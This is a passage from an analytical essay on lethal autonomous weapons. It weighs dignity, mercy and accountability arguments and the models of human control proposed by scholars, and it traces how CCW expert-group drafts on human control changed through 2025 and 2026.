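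Heller questions whether mercy is good even when it happens. At Anzio in the Second World War, some British soldiers saw a German soldier enjoying the spring weather, unaware that he was exposed. They scared him off instead of shooting him. Their sergeant was annoyed, because the man could now tell his comrades where the British trenches were. Heller adds that a soldier who escapes may kill later, and that an army whose soldiers often refused to fire would lose the war, which would be bad if it was resisting aggression. These points show that mercy can do harm, but not that soldiers should never show it. An army is unlikely to lose a war because its soldiers occasionally spare an unsuspecting enemy.

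The society argument is also weaker if drone crews already kill without feeling much, because its first premise is then only partly true of modern armies. Heller thinks that the person who programs or launches an autonomous weapon could feel the burden instead. That may be so, but launching a weapon doesn't guarantee that anyone will feel responsible for the deaths, so the army would have to make sure that someone does.

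### Could an accurate machine show more respect?

Kahn argues that dignity can also be a reason to use autonomous weapons. Civilians have dignity too, and attacking them ignores their choice not to fight. If a machine is better than soldiers at sparing civilians, respecting civilians' dignity may require the army to use it.

He develops this through three imagined cases. In each, an officer in a just war has to capture a position and has very accurate autonomous weapons available.

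- In the first case, the only soldiers available would probably attack civilians. Kahn thinks the officer may use the machines.
- In the second, capturing the position would also prevent large-scale atrocities. Kahn thinks she must use them.
- In the third, she has disciplined soldiers who would behave well, but the machines would still be better at telling civilians from fighters. Kahn thinks she must use them even then, unless there is some reason against it.

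Kahn takes seriously the feeling that machine killing is degrading. He imagines a university clearing a derelict building of disease-carrying vermin. Most people would accept sending in a robot to find and kill the animals, but would be appalled if it did the same to people, because that seems to treat them like rats. He grants for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons express this kind of contempt, but he considers some violations of dignity worse than others. Torture, rape and enslavement attack "basic" dignity because they damage a person's ability to direct their own life. An expression of contempt does not do this by itself, but failing to protect civilians does, because they end up injured or dead. Kahn holds that preventing violations of basic dignity takes priority, so he favors using the machines in the first case even if this insults the enemy soldiers.

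He doesn't consider that, in his first case, the officer could have the software propose targets and let a trustworthy person decide. This would keep much of the software's accuracy in telling civilians from soldiers and supply the missing judgment. Heyns likewise welcomes accurate machines under meaningful human control and thinks armies may even have a duty to use them. The conflict arises only if involving a person leads to more deaths, for instance because the enemy has jammed the link or the person makes the machine less accurate.

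For that situation, Heyns answers that human rights law already forbids some methods that might save lives. States may not torture a suspect, even to find a bomb, and the law limits the surveillance they may use to prevent attacks. The comparison with torture has a weakness. A ban on torture spares the suspect from torture, but a ban on autonomous weapons may not save the enemy soldier, because a human may kill him instead. The ban would then change only how he dies, and more civilians may die because of it.

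Heller thinks nobody can refute a person who would accept more deaths for the sake of dignity, because the disagreement comes down to whether one shares the premise. A numerical example can at least test how firmly people hold it. He cites three philosophers who consider a war in which autonomous weapons would cut civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000. It would be hard to explain to 9,000 families that their relatives had died so that a human could choose which enemy soldiers to kill. The recognition argument is still a reason against using the weapons in such a war, but it's hard to see it as decisive. The mercy argument is no stronger, because the small chance of mercy for combatants would have to outweigh thousands of civilian lives.

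The society argument is strongest here, because it covers more than a single war. Cutting deaths per war from 10,000 to 1,000 saves lives overall only if there are fewer than ten times as many wars. Heller himself thinks the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is that they would make it easier for democracies to go to war, since fewer of their soldiers would die. He adds that fewer civilian deaths would have the same effect. He also notes that most weapons of the past century have made war easier in this way, and nobody knows how large the effect would be.

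Kahn wrote in July 2022 that there were few if any situations in which autonomous weapons would reliably beat well-trained, conscientious soldiers at telling fighters from civilians. His argument is therefore mainly about what to develop. If dignity always forbids such weapons, research on them should stop, but if it sometimes requires them, research should continue, with protecting civilians as one of its aims.

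### A decision about whom?

Heyns is not entirely consistent about what the human has to decide. In an earlier chapter that Heller quotes, he wanted a human being to "decide afresh" each time anyone uses force. In the 2017 article, he wants deliberation somewhere in the process leading to an attack, but not necessarily for each shot. Only the later version remains plausible when autonomous weapons are compared with artillery. The table shows what each argument requires of the operator or commander.

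| Argument | What a person must decide | Gun A | Munition B | Program C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | That it is necessary to kill this person or this known group | Nothing, while it shoots only at drones | Possible before launch, if the commander knows which unit is in the valley | Possible for each entry |
| Mercy | Whether to spare this person, knowing their situation | Nothing | Possible only while the link holds and the picture is good enough | Possible only with recent information about the person |
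| Society | That this attack should go ahead, as a decision someone will own | Little, though somebody should still own the order to switch it on | The launch | The attack, whoever compiled the list |

Gun A avoids the three problems only because of what it shoots at. If the army pointed the same gun at the base's perimeter fence and set it to fire at anyone who approached, it would raise all three. The morning order to switch it on would be a decision about whoever came near that day, who might be a soldier on a raid or a deserter hoping to surrender.

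Munition B can meet the demand for recognition in one launch and fail in the next. If the commander sends it after a particular enemy company that scouts saw enter the valley ten minutes ago, and has considered whether killing those soldiers is necessary, she has made a decision about them. If she launches it at "armoured vehicles" in case any turn up, she has not. The mercy argument is stricter, because no decision before launch can take account of a crew who have stopped and are climbing out with their hands up. (By then the law may protect them too, so sparing them is no longer only a matter of mercy.)

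Program C can fail to protect dignity even though a person approves every entry by name. Suppose the analyst spends one second on each entry and sees only a name and a score. She doesn't know what the man has done, so she can't judge whether his death is necessary. Nothing on her screen could make her hesitate, which rules out mercy. By the evening she won't remember him, and if 1,000 approvals feel like data entry, nobody in the army has felt the gravity of 1,000 deaths. Her click satisfies only the crude strong form, on which any human involvement is enough, and that form has already failed. Heyns writes that a power to override a machine must be real, and that it is illusory if everything happens too fast for a human to decide.

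This can reverse the usual ranking of the systems. Munition B is an autonomous weapon and program C is not, but a commander who spends an hour deciding whether to send munition B after a particular company has thought more about the people she may kill than an analyst who clicks through program C's list of names.

One practical test of whether a decision was serious is to ask the analyst afterwards why the army attacked this man and whether anything could have changed her mind. If she can answer only by reading out his score, she did not decide about him, however long she spent on the case.

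### Banning weapons that target people

Since 2021 the ICRC has recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against people. It would permit others within limits, such as attacking only objects that are military by nature. The Holy See also wants a ban. Pope Francis told G7 leaders in June 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life.

The dignity arguments would support such a ban even if sensors improved, because killing people whom nobody has decided to kill is wrong however accurate the weapon is. Heyns describes a weapon that could enter a building and kill only the enemy commander inside, where a lawful bomb would also kill civilians. He thinks this weapon could count as being under meaningful human control, because a human has identified the man and the attack follows soon after. But if armies were likely to misuse such weapons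 elsewhere, he would consider a general rule against them, just as many states gave up landmines altogether even though some armies could have used them lawfully.

The line between people and objects doesn't fit the dignity arguments very well. Munition B may kill ten people when it destroys a troop carrier, but the ICRC's proposal would still treat the carrier as an object. Heyns thinks a machine reduces people to objects even more clearly when their deaths are incidental to its attack. A rule based on dignity alone would therefore cover any weapon that someone launches without having decided about the people it will probably kill, whether they are on foot or in a vehicle.

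The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people makes more sense if it rests on the need to correct machines' mistakes as well as on dignity. A tank is a military object whatever its crew are thinking, but whether a person is a lawful target can depend on a raised hand or a wound, which are hard for machines to interpret. Inspectors could also check a weapon's software for profiles of human bodies more easily than they could check what a commander had considered before launch. The ban would cover the clearest cases, but it would give vehicle crews less protection than the dignity arguments imply they should have.

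### Public opinion

Many people share the intuition behind these arguments. In a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans, 39% strongly opposed and 16% somewhat opposed weapons that make targeting and firing decisions without a human. In a survey of 28 countries that Human Rights Watch published in 2021, the figures were 41.9% and 19.4%. Of those opponents, 66.2% (about 41% of everyone surveyed) gave as a reason that letting machines kill would "cross a moral line".

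The philosopher Richard Dean (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems, revulsion, and respect*, warns against reading too much into these figures. The 2013 survey didn't ask people for their reasons, and respondents may have doubted the technology or opposed war in general. Saying that the weapons cross a moral line is also a rather circular reason, since it amounts to saying that they are wrong because they are wrong. Opinion also depends on the situation. In two survey experiments that the political scientist Michael Horowitz published in 2016, Americans were much more willing to use autonomous weapons if this would protect American soldiers.

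Sparrow, who wrote about the responsibility gap, has tried to make public revulsion part of the argument. What counts as respect depends partly on convention. For example, one society may burn its dead while another would be horrified to do so. If people widely regard being killed by a robot as degrading, using robots to kill shows disrespect, even if philosophers can't explain why. This argument would avoid most disputes about what machines understand.

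Dean agrees that even odd conventions carry some moral weight. He imagines a nation that believes copper contaminates the soul and asks its enemy not to use copper ammunition. If other bullets work as well, the enemy has some reason to use them. But if copper bullets would end the war sooner and with much less suffering, the request is easily outweighed. Likewise, a rule against touching strangers with the left hand is outweighed when someone needs both hands to pull a stranger from a burning car. Dean thinks respect for public feeling about autonomous weapons carries a similar weight. It could decide between two weapons that protect civilians equally well, but a real difference in the number of people who die would often outweigh it.

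## Dividing the purposes among people and stages

Suppose an army assigns one operator to munition B and asks her to serve all five purposes. If the picture becomes clear only eight seconds before impact, she has that long to check the vehicle, watch for a malfunction, consult someone and consider whether the crew must die. More time would help, but some of these tasks would still interfere with others.

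### Four conflicts

An operator who serves as a fail-safe has to act at once, while one who slows decisions down has to take time and consult other people. M. L. Cummings, a roboticist and former US Navy fighter pilot, points out in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that even a perfectly attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and react. An operator who has learned to seek a second opinion needs far longer.

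An army can often avoid this conflict by making a weapon slow to start and quick to stop. That works less well at gun A, because stopping during an attack lets drones through, so the operator has good reason to deliberate before stopping the gun, even though she must stop it quickly. Her commander can decide beforehand which signs require an immediate stop, such as the barrel turning towards the barracks, so that the operator only has to recognise them. The commander would again decide whether to switch the gun back on.

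Accuracy and dignity can conflict if B makes fewer mistakes than its operators. An operator should then rarely overrule B for the sake of correction, but dignity requires that she be free to spare a crew B has identified correctly, and that she see enough of them to consider it. The two purposes therefore require different screens. The designers in Davidovic's example hid a misleading detail so that staff would agree with the machine more often. By the same reasoning, they might blur the men sitting on a tank because the men distract operators from its outline. This could improve accuracy while removing the only thing that might make an operator hesitate.

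Davidovic herself doubts that anything is lost. She imagines an operator who targets a man because he is in enemy territory, wears the enemy's uniform, carries a rocket launcher and is approaching a friendly base. She also imagines an autonomous defence that attacks anyone who meets the same conditions. If the data are equally good, she sees no significant moral difference between the two. But an operator who looks at one man may also notice that he has dropped the launcher, which nobody thought to include in the conditions. Letting the operator call off attacks but not choose new ones would preserve most of B's accuracy.

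Accountability requires someone to answer for a wrong strike, and the operator is the easiest person to find. If the army punishes her for every strike she fails to stop, she may call off anything doubtful, including attacks on real targets. If it also punishes her for lost targets, she may be safest leaving B alone and saying that she trusted it. Others who could have prevented the harm may face little punishment. Cummings writes that the United States indemnifies weapons manufacturers against accidents on the battlefield, and she wants to end this, especially for autonomous weapons. A manufacturer that hid B's problem with school buses could then be held liable. The operator would still answer for what she could see and do in time, but she would not be a moral crumple zone who takes the blame for everyone else.

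More alarms can also lead an operator to find fewer errors. Suppose one operator supervises several copies of B for an hour, during which they make ten serious errors, and she needs a minute to check each alarm. On a sensitive setting, the software raises 200 alarms, nine of which flag serious errors. She can check only 60 alarms, or 30%, so on average she finds 2.7 errors. On a stricter setting, it raises 20 alarms, seven of which flag serious errors. She can check all 20 and find all seven errors, provided that each alarm leaves her enough time to act.

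An operator with other duties has even less attention to spare. Cummings notes that a pilot about to bomb a fixed target can call off the attack if civilians appear, but is also steering the aircraft to the release point and watching for enemy missiles. For B, the army could have one person watch the targets and another watch for malfunctions. Whoever chose the stricter setting should answer for the three errors it never flags, because the operator had no chance to see them.

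### Who does what for munition B

Each of these remedies gives some of the operator's work to another person, usually someone who acts earlier. An army can do this systematically over the weapon's life cycle, from design and testing to investigation and retirement. The table shows one possible division for munition B.

| Purpose | Design | Testing and legal review | Training | Authorisation | Use | Investigation |
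|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Designer sets target profiles and how close a match must be | Tester measures mistakes for each type of vehicle | Instructor teaches B's typical mistakes | Commander checks who uses the road, with the legal adviser | Operator calls off a wrong attack (empty without link) | Investigator reports mistakes to the designer |
| Fail-safe | Designer fits a timer and decides what B does without a link | Tester jams the link and checks that the timer works | Instructor drills the stop | Commander limits time, area and number of munitions | Operator stops a faulty B (empty without link) | Investigator finds the fault; senior officer grounds the other copies |
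| Accountability | Designer documents B's known limits | Reviewing lawyer signs the approval | Instructor certifies the operator | Commander signs the order and gives reasons | Operator records pictures and commands (empty without link) | Investigator establishes who could have prevented the harm |
| Slowing | Designer requires a second person's code for launch | Reviewing lawyer holds B back until the review is complete | Instructor rehearses refusing a rushed launch | Commander takes the time to consult | Nobody, with or without link | Investigator checks how long approval took |
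| Dignity | Designer leaves out profiles of human bodies | Reviewing lawyer asks when B may attack crewed vehicles | Instructor teaches signs of surrender | Commander decides about a known enemy unit | Operator spares a crew (empty without link) | Investigator asks why these people had to die |

Losing the link empties four cells in the "use" column. The fifth is already empty, because B never waits for anyone's consent during its search. People at other stages can make up for some of the loss. The designer's timer limits the damage from a malfunction, the commander can deliberate before launch, and investigators can still learn much from records made before B took off. But nobody can finish the correction or decide to spare a particular crew until B finds a vehicle.

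The columns also depend on one another. The commander can't set a sensible time limit if the tester never measured how often B mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, or if the instructor never mentioned it. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* bases control first on knowledge of the weapon, including the operator's and commander's understanding of its functions and effects, so naming people in the next two columns does little to secure control if the training column is empty.

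At gun A, no cell depends on a radio link, but the operator named under correction can do little when a drone is seconds away, and the dignity row hardly matters. With program C, analysts and a commander act on every target before another weapon attacks it, so they can slow decisions during use as well as beforehand. The danger with C is that the people named in the cells may all have too little time to do their jobs.

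### Amoroso and Tamburrini's if-then rules

The table doesn't settle when an army may do without an operator. Amoroso and Tamburrini would decide this with if-then rules, using five levels of control adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the targets and starts every attack.
2. A program suggests several targets, and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target, and a person has to approve it first.
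4. A program selects and attacks targets, and a supervisor can override it or abort the attack.
5. A program selects and attacks targets to achieve goals that people set beforehand, with no further human involvement.

The "if" part of a rule describes the weapon's mission, where an army will use it and how it carries out its task. The "then" part specifies the level of control. Levels 1 and 2 are the default for every weapon. An army may use level 3 or 4 only if an internationally agreed rule permits it. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider level 5 incompatible with meaningful human control.

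Verdiesen (2024), in *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, quotes one of their rules, which reads as follows in plainer words:

- IF the weapon serves only to defend, and only against objects,
- AND the army uses it in a sufficiently structured setting,
- THEN level 4 applies: operators must supervise its selection of targets and have the power to override its choices.

Gun A meets the first condition if it shoots only at drones, and the second if the sky around the base is free of civilian and friendly aircraft. The words "only against objects" bar the gun from firing at people near the fence, which the earlier exception for weapons that defend occupied sites or vehicles might have allowed.

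Munition B is at level 4 while its link works and at level 5 once the link fails. To comply with the default, the army would have to change B so that a person chooses the vehicle from the pictures before each attack.

Program C is at level 2 if the analyst chooses among several candidates, and at level 3 if she approves or rejects them one at a time. Amoroso and Tamburrini might allow level 3 for targets that an army already knows and has mapped, because people made the real decision during planning. That reasoning doesn't fit C very well, because the program does much of the planning by selecting the buildings that analysts consider.

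One weakness of the rules is that the levels, like the labels "in", "on" and "out of the loop", set no minimum time to react, so a supervisor with one second is still at level 4. Amoroso and Tamburrini try to address this with separate duties to train users in the weapon's limits and to design displays that are understandable and explain the machine's choices. But even a well-trained operator with a clear display may not have enough time.

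The other weakness is political. Amoroso and Tamburrini hope that states with weapons like the Phalanx would accept a strict default if they could negotiate exceptions for those weapons. But any weapon without an agreed exception falls under the default, so opponents of a new weapon could restrict it by withholding agreement. A state that expects to rely on such weapons therefore has reason to reject the scheme. The strict default does have an advantage over a list of banned weapons, because it covers a new kind of weapon before diplomats have discussed it.

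### Cummings's alternative: certification before use

Cummings would put most of the human contribution before launch. She thinks "meaningful human control" requires people to make life-and-death decisions under time pressure and with too much information, which they do badly. She proposes "meaningful human certification" instead. At the strategic layer, a senior person certifies that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. At the design layer, the manufacturer and the military have to prove that the weapon identifies targets, responds to unexpected events and follows the rules of engagement better than humans would in similar circumstances. They must also show it is well protected against hacking. International standards, which did not exist when she wrote, would set the tests.

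In her view, the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets the standard against fixed, well-mapped targets, which it can hit to within metres from more than 1,000 miles away. She judged in 2019 that weapons relying on machine learning to recognise moving or unexpected targets fell far short of it. Her evidence included image-recognition software that misidentified school buses and fire engines when they lay at unusual angles, as vehicles often do on a battlefield. Such software has improved since then, but a better version would still have to pass tests.

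To be 95% confident that B mistakes fewer than one civilian vehicle in 500 for a military one, testers would have to show it about 1,500 civilian vehicles and see no such mistakes. The vehicles, light and dust would have to resemble those B will meet in use. After a software update that changes how B recognises vehicles, the testers might have to start again.

Certifying the weapon doesn't help if people choose the wrong target. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with a satellite-guided bomb, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring more than 20 people. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. Cummings discusses this case herself and attributes the mistake partly to faulty maps and a review that missed the error. She replies that accountability is at least clear when an error occurs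 at the strategic layer. Her argument is more convincing for a bomb aimed at one building than for B, where the officer certifies a type of vehicle and never learns which one B will attack.

Suppose B passed every test and did better than human gunners. Cummings thinks an army would then be obliged to use such a weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini would still reject it at level 5, because they also want human control as a fail-safe and for the sake of dignity. Certification does less for those purposes, because tests of the design don't reveal a worn part in one copy, and no test before launch lets anyone spare a particular crew.

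States could combine the proposals by making certification a condition in the "if" part of a rule. Gun A would then qualify for level 4 only after its manufacturer and the army had shown that it reliably distinguished drones from helicopters. This would also address part of Cummings's complaint about supervision, because the operator would no longer be the main protection against a badly designed weapon.

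### Verdiesen's framework and the Dutch army

Verdiesen developed her Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework because she found that discussions of meaningful human control often concentrate on one operator and one machine. The framework has three layers: the weapon (technical), the people who use it (socio-technical) and the institutions that oversee them (governance). Each layer has three phases (before, during and after deployment), which gives nine blocks. She filled them with the instruments that the Dutch armed forces already use for conventional weapons.

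| Layer | Before deployment | During deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | UN or NATO mandate for the mission | The military's targeting process | Evaluation of the mission for parliament |
| Socio-technical | Rules of engagement, area of responsibility | Forward air controller, who can control a weapon's release | Report on each use, sent to the public prosecutor through the military police |
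| Technical | A setting that determines the level of control over the weapon | Guidance that corrects the course of some missiles | Assessment of the damage |

Verdiesen finds two gaps in control over a fully autonomous weapon, both during deployment. In the socio-technical layer, nobody controls the weapon's individual actions once it is under way. In the governance layer, the military runs the targeting process itself, and no independent institution monitors the weapon's use. She also finds that lessons from the final evaluation often don't reach the next mandate, possibly because the UN or NATO writes the mandate while each country conducts its own evaluation.

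To close the gaps, Verdiesen uses the "Glass Box", a method for monitoring systems whose inner workings nobody can see. People translate a value such as lawfulness into observable requirements, such as staying inside a permitted area, and then check whether the system met them. She tried this in a simulation of autonomous surveillance drones, where users set limits before the flight and checked for violations afterwards. She assumed that communication during the flight was impossible, for instance because of jamming, so nobody could notice a violation or intervene while the drones were flying. The method could help an army improve its next mission, but in this simulation it did not close the gap during deployment.

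Verdiesen acknowledges that the framework still needs formal validation. *Ethical Oversight Under Fire*, Schipper's (2025) master's thesis on the Royal Netherlands Army, takes a first, modest look at how it might work in practice, using three policy documents and interviews with eleven people from the operational, legal and technical sides of the Dutch military. Schipper concludes that the framework is useful for finding gaps in oversight but not for working out how to close them. The Glass Box works better for limits such as a permitted area than for distinction or proportionality, which are much harder to turn into something people can observe.

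The thesis found weaknesses in all three phases. Before deployment, a single legal review isn't enough if a weapon's software keeps changing. One interviewee described a debate about whether each important update should go back to the central review committee. The alternative is to train legal advisers in operational units to do quick reviews, because otherwise an update may go unused until one of the very few qualified people can look at it. Sending updates back to the committee slows decisions down, which may be desirable, but it could also leave soldiers with an older version that makes more mistakes.

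During deployment, the problem is that an army hands over targeting decisions to weapons that can't reliably comply with international humanitarian law. Afterwards, the army may be unable to establish what happened. Interviewees thought a weapon's log could be more reliable than soldiers' memories, especially when witnesses fear punishment. Since a loitering munition's log is usually lost with it, one proposal was to send an observation drone as well. For munition B, this could preserve accountability after the link drops, if the drone stored its pictures and returned.

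Two other findings are relevant to the table for munition B. One interviewee called it an "organizational responsibility" to ensure that a neural network performs well. This rightly keeps an army from blaming one engineer, but if the table's testing cell lists only "the organisation", an investigator still has to find out who accepted the results. The second finding is that a single Dutch agency handles all agreements with manufacturers, so lessons from soldiers and investigators may take longer to reach the designers.

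Eleven interviews in one country can't show how common these problems are, and the framework had never been used in a real operation. The interviewees could describe how their army reviews weapons and investigates their use, but much of what they said about autonomous weapons was prediction.

### Is anyone in control when the weapon fires?

An army could use a full table to claim control over a weapon that nobody is controlling. Even if the designer, the tester, the lawyer and the commander have all done their part, nobody can intervene when a school bus drives into view while B is over the valley without a link. Amoroso and Tamburrini raise this objection against the Dutch government's "wider loop" approach, under which commanders can exercise meaningful control while planning an attack. They argue that planning is little help when a weapon searches for targets nobody knew about beforehand,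 and that the approach is especially troubling where there are civilians.

Defenders of distributed control can answer that nobody controls an artillery shell in flight either. But a shell lands soon after the crew fires it, whereas B may search for an hour while conditions in the valley change.

Dividing the work can also lead each person to assume that somebody else has checked. Three independent checks that each catch half of all errors let through one error in eight. But if all three people rely on the same wrong map, they all miss the error. To get the benefit of several checks, an army needs people with different sources of information.

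Even people in direct control can fail if nobody tells them what they need to know. On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. As Cummings recounts, someone on the radar aircraft supporting the patrol had given the helicopters permission to enter the zone, but the controller on the same aircraft who was talking to the fighters didn't know this. One government investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the accident.

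This case supports the objection, because several people shared control of the airspace and the essential fact never reached the pilots. But it also counts against relying on whoever is in control at the last moment, because the pilots who decided to fire had mistaken the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters.

The objection therefore holds for B when B searches a busy valley for an hour, because no one can provide the missing correction at another stage. It is much weaker for a short search over empty desert, and for accountability and slowing, which people can serve before launch. An army could make one person, presumably the commander, responsible for going through the "use" column before every launch and recording what will replace the operator in each cell if the link drops. If the commander can't say what would keep B from hitting a bus, the army should not launch it.

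## Which purposes current rules secure

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The closest equivalent is the final report of the CCW's expert group. States adopted it by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The report is not legally binding, but governments argued over individual words in it, and those arguments show which purposes of human control they were ready to accept.

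The chair summarised the report a week later for states preparing the CCW's review conference, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report's central requirement is "control and human judgement", so that the use of these weapons complies with international law applicable in armed conflict. Compliance overlaps with two of the five purposes, correction and accountability, because the law requires attackers to verify targets and cancel attacks that turn out to be wrong, and requires someone to answer for violations. The law doesn't require anyone to slow down for its own sake, and it lets commanders attack enemy soldiers without a separate decision about each one. A text based on compliance will therefore tend to neglect slowing and dignity.

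### The December 2025 draft, clause by clause

The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS shows this pattern already. The table lists its main clauses on the human role.

| Clause | Purpose it serves | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| States may not use a weapon if they cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires | Fail-safe, accountability | Sets no standard of prediction |
| A human assesses the legal obligations | Correction | The assessment can come before launch |
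| Those in command give due regard to ethical considerations | Dignity | Names no particular consideration |
| Users limit target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Fail-safe, and slowing if someone must renew permission | Gives no figures |
| The weapon cannot significantly change its mission without a human | Fail-safe, slowing | Any human may do |
| Users can deactivate the weapon in time, and/or it disables itself | Fail-safe | A timer may replace the operator |
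| The weapon stays inside a perimeter and attacks only military objects | Correction, fail-safe | It can still misidentify an object |
| States review, test and train before use | Correction, fail-safe, accountability | Sets no pass mark |
| States reduce automation bias | Correction | Only "as much as possible" |
| States investigate incidents and ensure individual accountability | Accountability | The investigation is internal |

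Munition B could meet most of these conditions without a radio link. Its commander can assess whether the attack is lawful before launch, choose a small area and set a timer. No clause requires anyone to look at the vehicle that B finds, so the rules don't secure correction after launch.

The draft's verbs also differ in strength, since states "should" ensure human judgement and control through the listed measures but "must" ensure individual accountability and effective mechanisms for investigation. The draft is therefore firmer about holding someone accountable for a wrong strike than about giving that person the means to prevent it. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the campaign Stop Killer Robots objected to separating accountability from control, arguing that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. This slightly overstates the link, because a commander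 can be held accountable for launching a weapon she can't recall, as long as the army told her how it behaves.

The draft also did not ban weapons that inherently lack human control. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) called for an explicit ban and treated the choice between the terms "meaningful human control" and "context-appropriate human judgment and control" as minor. Without such a ban, a state that can't provide this control has failed to do something it should, but may still be free to use the weapon.

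### Gains and losses in the July 2026 draft

The July draft kept most of the measures on human control. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) lists four: a responsible chain of command, limits on the operation, human authority over changes to the mission, and a way to deactivate the weapon.

But it no longer restricted weapons to military objects. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed restoring this restriction as a limit to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Its example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes it. The limit protects against such outdated information because a tank doesn't become civilian between launch and impact. It would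 do less for the school bus that B mistook for a troop carrier, because it would still allow attacks on real troop carriers, which are military by nature. Protecting the school bus also requires a sensor that can recognise it.

The July draft required these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, but none of these four words appears in the December draft. Predictability helps a commander know the risk she is accepting, and reliability reduces the errors that people have to correct. An investigator needs traceability to reconstruct what the weapon did and explainability to learn why. These requirements would have improved accountability more than anything else in the July draft.

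### Why two words changed places

For the last week of talks, the chair proposed replacing "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgement". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows why delegations spent hours debating a change that looks stylistic.

Israel had objected to the old phrase because it suggests that ongoing human control over the weapon is required. Its delegate argued that people also exercise judgement when they design the system, set its limits, plan the mission and decide to activate it. The United Kingdom also supported the change. It regarded human mechanisms as only one part of the controls that keep an attack lawful, and thought it critical that a human makes the legal judgement.

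Pakistan replied that "control" without "human" in front of it could suggest that a machine might control itself. Sri Lanka wanted the word "judgement" to come first because weighing proportionality or recognising surrender takes human reasoning, and because criminal liability depends on a person's intent and knowledge. Belgium pointed out that many states had already given up "meaningful human control" to agree on the phrase they were now being asked to reverse.

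The new order makes it easier to count munition B's timer as control and the commander's launch decision as human judgement. Together, the timer and the launch decision give people in the valley a fair degree of fail-safe protection. But they provide no means of correction once the link drops, and B's army could still claim to have met the requirement.

Ireland tried to close that gap with a proposal that required people to remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore thought this impossible for air defence, where threats arrive within seconds, and Finland pointed out that every weapon has a point after which nobody can abort the attack. Norway answered that the proposal did not mean constant control. If the law requires a judgement at some point, somebody must be able to apply that judgement to the weapon then.

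Norway's reading would permit gun A, whose operator can't consider each incoming drone, but it would make B harder to justify. When B has no link, nobody can see that its target is civilian, so an army could claim that the duty to cancel never arises. If armies had to retain the capacity to reassess, that claim would be much harder to make.

Another wording let people exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they had determined that the use would comply with the law. Pakistan feared that this determination would replace control. A commander could satisfy the text by concluding in good faith that an attack would be lawful, however little power she had over the weapon afterwards. Pakistan's delegate distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, the ability to act. Israel also objected to the proviso, but because it might require a human determination before every use.

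### What the United States proposed

The American delegation sought weaker language in places, but it also proposed several changes that would have strengthened the text. Under the chair's version, it was enough that those responsible "can" limit the weapon's effects. The Americans thought this too weak because the law requires humans to actually limit the effects as necessary. They also proposed a new measure under which people would redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, or monitor the weapon and intervene, "to the extent feasible". This measure serves the purpose of correction, and was a reply to Ireland's worry about long gaps between the human decision and the strike.

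In their view, three measures are always necessary: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects and steps to limit civilian harm. But how thorough these measures must be depends on what is feasible. The delegate gave the example of the assessment, which depends on how much time people have to conduct it.

Under the American approach, the time available determines how thorough the assessment is. An analyst with 12 minutes per target does a 12-minute assessment, and one with 20 seconds does what she can in 20 seconds. Slowing would instead require the attack to wait for the assessment. The American approach is realistic for an incoming missile, but for program C's list of buildings, it would let the commander create the time shortage that then excuses the short review.

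The United States also opposed requiring "timely" deactivation, because the law sets no abstract time limit on a weapon's operation. It preferred a requirement to neutralise a weapon, where feasible, once the weapon no longer serves its military purpose. That requirement would cover a munition still circling after the battle, but it is poorly suited to a malfunction, since destroying tanks may remain a valid purpose while B attacks tractors.

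The chair's paper had dropped the limit on the number of engagements, and Denmark welcomed the change. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted the limit back. Norway argued that a weapon that must stop and get permission again stays closer to what its commander intended. The limit is the cap from gun A, and nothing else in the drafts came as close to slowing a weapon after activation.

### What the adopted report lost

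On 3 September the chair circulated another draft, which he explained in a session recorded by the United Nations (2026). He had deleted the paragraph on manufacturing, acquiring and transferring weapons that can't comply with the law. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and "should" risked weakening existing duties, so he left the matter to future negotiations. He also changed a requirement to ensure understanding of the weapon to a requirement to ensure that it can be understood, because nobody can guarantee what another person understands.

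The second change matters because a weapon can be understandable even if its operator has never read the manual. This may be enough for accountability, since a commander who could have learned the risk can fairly be held responsible for ignoring it. But correction requires the operator to understand the weapon before it makes a mistake.

The text changed again before it was adopted the next day. According to Human Rights Watch, the final version no longer referred to design and development, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The group says Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. Human Rights Watch has a stake in the outcome because it campaigns for a treaty, but Austria's delegate independently complained that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at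 the last minute.

Deleting "ethical considerations" matters for dignity because it was the only phrase in the list of control measures that prompted a commander to consider anything beyond whether the attack was lawful. Deleting the four technical terms harms accountability more than the other purposes. A state can still promise to investigate a strike, but the text no longer calls for a weapon whose actions an investigator can trace. The reference to design and development mattered because the people who design and develop B decide what it will do without a link.

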